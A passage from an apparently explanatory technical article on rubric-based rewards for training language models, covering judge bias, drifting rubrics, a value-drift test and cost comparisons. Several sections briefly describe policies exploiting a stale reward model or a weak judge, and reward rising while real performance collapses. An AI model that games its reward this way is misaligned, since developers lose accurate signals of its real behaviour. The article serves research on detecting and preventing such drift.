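Weng and colleagues did not retrain a policy with Qwen's rubrics, because running the full model was too expensive. 机器之心's *NeurIPS 2026｜小红书 × 复旦大学用DR-Rubric为开放式强化学习构建评分标准* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes DR-Rubric, a method from the company Xiaohongshu and Fudan University in which a model searches for evidence about a prompt before it writes the criteria. The DR-Rubric team did train policies, using the same 8-billion-parameter model each time and changing the source of the rubrics.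 Rubrics from GPT-5 were strongest on research tasks, Gemini's gave more balanced results, and rubrics that the policy wrote itself did especially well on general reasoning. These differences are in ability, not values, but they confirm that the rubric writer's choices carry over into the policy.

Expert guidance can replace some of those choices. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), two AI coding agents wrote different scales for judging the quality of an answer's sources. A judge built with expert guidance agreed with experts better than either agent's version, though its correlation with the experts' overall ratings was only 0.37.

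### The judge's taste

Training can pass a judge's own preferences on to the policy. Meta published an example in September 2026 and a fuller account the following month. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed one section, such as the abstract or introduction, from high-quality research papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each write a replacement of similar length. Both models then judged which section was better, seeing each pair in both orders. They preferred the AI-written section to the expert's original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writer and the judge.

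Using a rubric made this worse. When GPT-5.6 wrote the instructions for generating each section's rubric, the AI-written section scored higher every time. Li and colleagues found that these first rubrics were long lists of the paper's claims, methods and results. They rewarded sections that retold the whole paper and penalised experts for details the experts had deliberately left out. The rubrics' criteria were therefore part of the cause, and replacing only the judge might not have fixed the problem.

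Their remedy uses the experts' writing to correct the rubrics:

1. A model follows a general instruction to write a rubric for each missing section.
2. A judge uses the rubric to score the expert's section and an AI-written one.
3. Another model sees the gap between the scores and the cases where the AI won, and revises the general instruction. A length limit stops it from simply adding requirements.
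4. After several rounds, the team keeps the instruction that most favours the experts.

On five papers not used in the revision, the expert went from trailing by an average of 4.2 points to leading by 2.76. The improved rubrics rewarded careful selection, economy and keeping to the section's purpose. Li and colleagues then trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to write sections, and rebuilt the rubrics as the model improved. Its score on the least favourable of three sets of rubrics rose from 8.1 to 9.6, on a scale where the experts' sections score 10.

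The human evidence is much more limited. In blind comparisons of sections written for their own papers, the researchers preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times to 2. With 18 comparisons, the true preference rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 99%. They didn't compare the sections with their own writing, so the result doesn't show that the trained model writes as well as an expert. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that readers preferred the trained model's stories 19 times to 1, which brings the total to 38 human judgements. On Wikipedia articles, the trained model scored only 4.0 out of 10 under Meta's rubrics, up from 2.7.

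A judge that prefers AI writing is sometimes right. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI-written reviews of academic papers better than those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that former journal editors who did not know who had written the reviews also preferred the AI's in most cases. This may be because a peer review, unlike an abstract, benefits from covering everything. Meta's remedy depends on the expert's version being better, so using it on peer reviews could produce rubrics that favour worse reviews. Developers need human judgements for each kind of task before deciding that a judge's preference for AI writing is a fault.

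### Stale scorers and moving criteria

The policy's answers change during training, but a frozen reward model does not. Suppose hardly any of the comparisons used to train the reward model involved a promise of compensation. This does not matter while the policy rarely makes such promises. If it starts to make them often, their scores depend on how the reward model happens to generalise, which nobody has checked. The reward model is then out of date, and the policy may exploit its mistakes.

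Training the scorer alongside the policy keeps the scorer up to date. Facebook Research's *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model* describes a scorer that reasons before giving a reward and learns from the current policy's answers. The paper treats scoring with rubrics as a special case of this approach, because the scorer can also apply unwritten criteria. Those criteria can change without leaving written versions to compare.

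Rubrics become outdated too, for example when every rollout meets the same criteria. In online rubric elicitation, a model compares new answers during training and adds criteria for differences that the current rubric misses. Scale AI's conference talk *New Frontier of AI* presents "Dynamic Rubrics" of this kind. If the policy begins to blame Dana for the delay, the model could add a criterion against doing so. But if recent answers differ mainly in how confident they sound, the model could add a criterion for sounding confident, which the company never wanted.

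Training with evolving rubrics, as in the research agent DR Tulu, changes more of the reward. Shan and Shao's survey lists DR Tulu's general criteria, its criteria for each prompt and its way of combining scores as evolving, so little in the reward can serve as a fixed reference.

EvoLM builds pairs of better and worse answers from the policy's own outputs and has a frozen judge score them with a new rubric. A rubric is more useful if it gives the better answer a larger lead. Suppose a rubric that mentions the date gives A 0.9 and B 0.5, while one about warmth gives A 0.6 and B 0.8. If A is labeled as better, EvoLM learns to write rubrics more like the first. Because the judge is frozen, any change in scores comes from the rubric's new wording and not from a change in the judge. But freezing the judge does not protect against wrong labels, so if B were labeled as better by mistake, EvoLM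 would learn to reward warmth.

In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues describe agents generating and revising their own standards as a way to drive open-ended growth in ability. But Shan and Shao warn that updating the rubrics and the policy together risks feedback loops, drifting criteria and dependence on the evaluator.

DR-Rubric provides some evidence for both views. After each round of training, the policy wrote the rubrics for the next. Its average score over six benchmarks was 60.8 after the first round of self-written rubrics, 60.2 after the second and 61.2 after the third. Retraining the original policy on each round's rubrics separately produced the same dip for the second round, so the rubrics probably caused it. Training beyond the third round could raise the reward while real performance collapsed.

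The rubrics changed far more than the scores did, so a developer who looked only at the average score would have missed nearly all of the change. 机器之心 reports a word overlap of 0.13 to 0.15 between rounds, which is the number of words that appear in both sets of rubrics divided by the number that appear in at least one. If each set used 100 different words, about 25 would appear in both. Some of the difference may be rephrasing, but the criteria in the second round were also more specific and used more numerical thresholds.

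Several safeguards let the criteria adapt while keeping a fixed standard for comparison. In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) change the weights that POW3R uses in training but keep the original human weights for evaluation. Meta's team trained on both earlier and new rubrics, so that a new set could not simply replace the old standard, and kept its third set for testing only. A developer can also save every version of the criteria and require a person to approve any new criterion on a sensitive subject.

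### Which changes a developer can see

The two methods differ most in what they reveal when the source of the criteria changes.

| What changes | Single reward model | Per-prompt specification |
|---|---|---|
| The people or model setting the standard | The guidelines and new comparisons give clues | The new criteria show it |
| The model that does the scoring | Only rescoring shows it | Only rescoring shows it |
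| The policy's answers | Human ratings of new answers show it | Human ratings of new answers show it |
| The criteria during training | Does not apply, unless the scorer also trains | Saved versions show it |

A per-prompt specification has the advantage in two rows, but a text comparison may show too many differences to be useful. The word overlap between GPT-5's rubrics and the self-written ones in DR-Rubric was about 0.03. A developer who compared them would see that almost every line had changed, but not which changes affect the company's values. Rescoring a fixed set of answers reduces those differences to a few numbers, and it works for both methods.

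### A drift test

The test uses pairs of answers that are both competent but differ in one value. These are examples of what a pair might contrast.

| Value | Prompt | One answer | The other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candour or reassurance | Explain that a refund is late because a clerk lost the form | Names the clerk's mistake | Mentions "a delay in processing" |
| Independence or relationships | Should I take a better job far from my family? | Starts with the career | Starts with the family |
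| Customer or company | Is my refund late? | Adds that the customer can claim a late-payment fee | Answers only the question |

1. Choose the values that matter for the product, and write about 200 pairs for each. Match the two answers for length and quality. As in the study by Christian and colleagues, ask some questions in the opposite form, such as what the user should avoid, to check that the scorer responds to the value and not to particular words.
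2. Have the people responsible for the product record which answer they want, or that either is fine, before they see any scores. Keep a quarter of the pairs away from anyone who writes or tunes the rubrics.
3. Score all the pairs with the current system several times, to learn how many choices change when nothing else does. If a model writes the rubrics, generate new ones for some of these runs.
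4. Rescore the pairs at every change of rubric writer, judge or reward model, and change one part at a time. For a new rubric writer, regenerate the rubrics and keep the old judge. For a new judge, keep the old rubrics.
5. For each value, count the pairs that switch in each direction. If b pairs switch towards candour and c switch away from it, calculate

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

A z above about 2 or below about −2 is unlikely to be due to chance. Suppose the old scorer chose the candid answer in 120 of 200 pairs and the new one chooses it in 100, with 15 pairs switching towards candour and 35 away. Then z is −20/√50, or about −2.8, and the reward has moved towards reassurance. If 30 pairs switch each way, z is zero, but 30% of the choices have changed, which is worth investigating if far fewer changed in step 3. With ten values, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will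 pass the threshold by chance, so any shift should be confirmed on new pairs.

6. During training, add pairs of recent rollouts and have people judge them. The original pairs cannot reveal a stale reward model, because a frozen model will score them exactly as before.
7. When a value has shifted, have a named person accept the change or reverse it, and record the reason. With rubrics, the repair may be one criterion added to every relevant prompt. With a single reward model, it usually means new comparisons that target the value, followed by another run of the whole test, because retraining can shift other values too.

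## Estimating the cost of each method

A reward model is expensive to set up but very cheap to use. A per-prompt specification is cheap to set up if a model writes the criteria, but the developer then has to pay for a judge to read every answer.

### The two formulas

In a run with P prompts, G answers to each and E passes through the prompts, the scorer has to score N = P × G × E answers. The costs are

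$$C_{\text{model}} = n\,l + T + N s \qquad\qquad C_{\text{spec}} = P w + N m j$$

For the reward model, n is the number of comparisons, l is the price of labelling one comparison, T is the cost of training, and s is the price of scoring one answer. For the specifications, w is the price of writing and checking one specification, m is the number of judge calls per answer, and j is the price of one call. Small programs that check exact requirements cost almost nothing to run. A developer can reuse the rubrics on every pass but has to pay for scoring again, because the policy generates new answers each time.

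### A run with 320,000 answers

Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 20,000 prompts with 16 answers to each, which makes 320,000 answers per pass through the prompts. A single reward model needs 320,000 forward passes to score them. With ten criteria per rubric, a judge that marks each criterion separately needs 3.2 million calls, and one that marks them together needs 320,000 longer calls. Writing the rubrics takes a further 20,000 calls, made only once, which would cost $1,000 at an assumed 5 cents each.

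Other designs need different numbers of calls. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) puts at most four criteria in a call, which would mean 960,000 calls here. The Open Rubric System would make 300,000 comparisons, but the judge reads two answers and writes new criteria for each one. According to *EvoLM* (2026), RLCER writes a rubric for every rollout and needs G² judge calls per prompt, which would mean 5.12 million calls here.

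Suppose a prompt and answer take 800 tokens together, the judge's instructions take 200, and each criterion takes 40. The reward model then processes 256 million tokens per pass. A judge processes 448 million if it scores the criteria together and 3.3 billion if it scores them separately.

Current prices come from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which compared ordinary judges with "decision models" that return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. One of these, Jev, cost $0.042 per million input tokens in September 2026, and Perplexity's Decider cost $0.02 in October. Output was free for both. For 5,003 verdicts, GPT-5.6 Luna cost $1.84 when it judged one criterion at a time and $1.01 when it read whole rubrics. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost about $4.16 and Gemini 3.8 Flash about $20.50, both judging one criterion at a time. The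 table scales these figures up to the worked run.

| Scorer | Calls | Estimated cost of one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model, at the Decider's rate | 320,000 | $5 |
| Decision model, all criteria together | 320,000 | $9 to $19 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, all criteria together | 320,000 | $650 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, one criterion at a time | 3.2 million | $1,180 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one criterion at a time | 3.2 million | $2,660 |
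| Gemini 3.8 Flash, one criterion at a time | 3.2 million | $13,100 |

The Decider has 27 billion parameters and, like a reward model, writes no text, so its rate is a reasonable guide for a smaller reward model. The other judges' figures depend on the length of the texts in that study, and longer answers would cost more.

*PReMISE* (2026) provides a check on these estimates. Its experiments used over 3.2 million calls to models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, at an estimated cost of $4,200 to $5,500. That estimate uses batch prices, which are about half the normal rate and apply to work that can wait. Reinforcement learning usually needs the scores before the next update, so the same calls would probably cost about twice as much.

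### What teams have measured

These sums are small compared with the cost of the GPUs that train the policy. The larger expense may be running a judge on the developer's own hardware, or leaving the training GPUs idle until the scores arrive.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* used a 72-billion-parameter judge, which took 92 hours to grade the answers on eight H100 GPUs. Training the policy on the same machine took about 3 hours. Most of the grading time went on scoring each criterion 25 times. Grading took 72 hours with ten scores per criterion, 40 with five and 32 with three, but the gains on FollowBench were somewhat smaller. The judge also graded only two answers per prompt, in a single round. Reinforcement learning with 16 answers per prompt would need far more grading.

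Weng and colleagues timed each training step, using a simple rule-based reward as the baseline.

| Reward | Seconds per step | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 313 | – |
| Newer judge, scoring after all answers are written | 563 | 79.9% |
| Newer judge, scoring while the policy writes | 449 | 43.5% |
| Older, faster judge, scoring while the policy writes | 337 | 7.7% |

Asynchronous scoring, in which the judge starts on finished answers while the policy is still generating others, removed nearly half of the delay. The judge still used 16 GPUs in addition to the 16 that trained the policy. If the judge's GPUs served no other run, the 43.5% increase in time would mean nearly three times the GPU-hours. The faster judge was less accurate on RewardBench 2. A learned reward model would also have added some time, but the team did not measure how much.

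A hosted judge avoids the extra GPUs, but its API can slow training. The main run in *RubricEM* (2026), which trained a research agent, used 32 GPUs for 7 days. The team then cut the number to 16 for the remaining 13 days because the judge's API couldn't keep up.

Extra computation may also improve results only slightly. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jayarao and colleagues in which rubric guidance gave only a marginal improvement while using more than eight times the computation. Chen and colleagues do not give the baseline for that multiple, so it cannot be used as m × j in the formula. The finding is still a good reason to compare a judge with and without the rubric before starting a full run.

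### The cost of people's time

Human labour can cost far more than any of the model calls. In JudgmentBench, lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes to compare two answers. At that rate, 100,000 comparisons take about 3,200 hours. Ordinary chat answers are probably quicker to compare. Ranking several answers at once, as InstructGPT's contractors did, also produces more comparisons per answer read.

Writing criteria is much slower. Chen and colleagues report that ResearchRubrics, a benchmark for long research reports, took more than 2,800 hours for 2,593 criteria, or about 65 minutes each. ExpertLongBench took over 10 hours of expert time per task. At either rate, 20,000 expert-written rubrics would take at least 200,000 hours, the equivalent of about 100 people working for a year. HealthBench needed 262 physicians for only 5,000 conversations.

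Hardly any developer could pay physicians to write rubrics for a large training set, so large sets depend on model-written rubrics. These can work about as well as physicians' rubrics if the model has reference answers, but those answers also cost money unless they already exist. Somebody still has to check the rubrics. Reading all 20,000 at a minute each would take 333 hours, while reading a random sample of 299 would take about five.

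*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) used much less expert time. Experts graded about 100 rewritten search queries and explained their grades, and the team turned the explanations into a rubric with four weighted criteria. A judge then applied the rubric throughout training. Even at ten minutes per example, the experts' work would take about 17 hours. The policy retrieved the right documents up to 6% more often than with sparser rewards, although the new reward also included an automatic measure of retrieval. The method saves time by using one rubric for every query, but that rubric would not include details specific to one prompt, such as Dana's date.

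### Ways to reduce the cost of judging

Rubrics written before training can serve several runs. If a developer trains four policies on the same prompts, the time spent writing rubrics per run falls to a quarter. Reuse saves the most time when the rubric writer is slow. Weng and colleagues needed about 6 hours on 16 GPUs to write rubrics for 1,865 prompts with Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, and about 10 minutes through GPT-5's API. At the Qwen model's rate, 20,000 rubrics would take about 64 hours.

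Marking all the criteria in one call avoids sending the same answer repeatedly. *RubricEM* estimates that this cut its judge's API cost by 60% to 70%, while Luna's bill fell by 45%. The saving is probably larger for a research agent because its answers are long. But marking the criteria together is less accurate, since GPT-4.1 judged single criteria better than whole checklists.

A developer who judges criteria separately can still save money through caching, in which the provider stores text that several calls share and charges less to reread it. Shan and Shao treat per-prompt rubrics as text that a judge can't cache. That is true from one prompt to the next, but the 16 answers to one prompt share a rubric, and the ten calls about one answer share that answer. Putting the shared text first in each call lets the provider cache it.

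Judges can also use less computation on minor criteria. Weng and colleagues turned off the judge's step-by-step reasoning for criteria with the two lowest weights and noticed no loss in preliminary trials. Yazdani and colleagues use their estimates of each criterion's difficulty and discrimination to choose which criteria to judge.

Rubrics may make a smaller judge good enough. Gunjal and colleagues had judges of different sizes choose between approved medical answers and deliberately damaged versions. Rubrics helped every judge, and helped the smallest most. But spotting deliberate damage is easier than ranking similar rollouts, and a policy may learn to exploit a weak judge's mistakes.

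Decision models are cheaper still. In the main comparison, Rao and Callison-Burch found Jev significantly less accurate than a low-priced LLM judge in only 4 of 27 tests, and the Decider in 5. Sending only the uncertain verdicts to an LLM saved money but raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, because the judges made the same mistakes. On Jev's most confident errors, the LLM judges repeated its answer 96% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors were independent. The study graded fixed answers, so it doesn't show how well decision models work as a training reward.

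### Distilling rubric judgements into a small scorer

A developer can use a strong judge model to grade a sample of answers against rubrics, then train a smaller judge to imitate its verdicts. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the internal states of an unmodified 1.7-billion-parameter model. The model receives the prompt, the answer and one criterion, and the probe estimates the probability that the answer meets the criterion. The 3,766 GPT-4o verdicts used for training cost about $2.43.

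| | 1.7-billion-parameter probe | 8-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judging time | 2.33 hours | 24.98 hours |
| Length of the training run | 8.9 hours | 11.2 hours |
| Policy's final score (0.232 before training) | 0.643 | 0.594 |

The probe made judging almost 11 times faster but shortened the whole run by only about a fifth, because judging ran in parallel and the rest of training took as long as before. GPT-4o also scored the final policies, which may have favoured the policy trained on GPT-4o's verdicts. Bigger probes imitated GPT-4o more accurately but trained worse policies, because they gave too many rollouts nearly the same high score, which leaves GRPO little difference to learn from.

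Tencent uses distillation on a much larger scale in Yuanbao Search, a search engine that writes an answer from the documents it finds. Lu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *From Relevance to Utility*, describe the system in a November paper. It scores documents, but the same steps could apply to a policy's answers:

1. Language models write a rubric for each query, listing what the documents should contain and what faults they should avoid.
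2. A 235-billion-parameter model uses the rubrics to grade 200,000 pairs of queries and documents from 0 to 3.
3. A 4-billion-parameter model learns to give the same grades with the rubric in view, and then grades millions more pairs.
4. Those grades train two other small models, which search for documents and rank them without seeing a rubric.

After step 3, the scorer takes little compute but still reads written criteria, so a developer can change the criteria without retraining it. After step 4, the criteria are in the weights, as in a single reward model. Tencent did not distil everything, and a judge that reads the rubric still provides the reward for a third model, which chooses the final set of documents.

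In blind comparisons, people preferred the new system more often than the old one, by a margin of 8.52% of all comparisons. That figure covers the whole system, including the undistilled part. Having one language model write the rubrics instead of three would save resources, and in the study it lowered agreement with human judgements only from 79.3% to 77.7%.

### When each method is cheaper

Setting the two formulas equal gives the number of answers at which a reward model has paid for itself:

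$$N^* = \frac{n\,l + T - P w}{m j - s}$$

At an assumed $50 an hour, the 3,200 hours of human comparisons cost about $160,000, and the other set-up costs are small beside that. The reward model recovers its set-up cost after about 12 passes of the worked run if the alternative is Gemini 3.8 Flash judging one criterion at a time, or after about 135 if it is Luna. A single project would not run that many passes, but a company that trains many policies to the same standard could.

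The result is very different if a model labels the comparisons. At the average price per call in *PReMISE*, 100,000 labels would cost about $150, which the reward model would recover during the first pass. An existing open reward model has no labelling cost. A trained scorer is therefore the better choice when there are many prompts and the standard is stable, provided that its labels are good enough.

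Rubrics have an advantage when requirements change often. Suppose the company decides that refund messages may now offer a £20 voucher, and 1% of the prompts concern refunds. It would edit one criterion in each of the 200 refund rubrics, whereas with a reward model it would have to pay for new comparisons and retraining. Rubrics also suit new domains, because a developer can write criteria before any comparisons exist.

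Falling model prices strengthen the case for rubrics over human comparisons, because j falls while people's wages do not. If Luna's price fell tenfold, the break-even point would rise from about 135 passes to about 1,350. But cheaper models also make labels and distillation cheaper, so the dollar gap between rubrics and a reward model trained on AI labels would shrink. Speed could then matter more than price, as it did in *RubricEM*, where GPUs had to wait for the judge. A developer could also spend the savings on a stronger judge or on several rubrics per prompt, in which case the bill would fall more slowly than the price.
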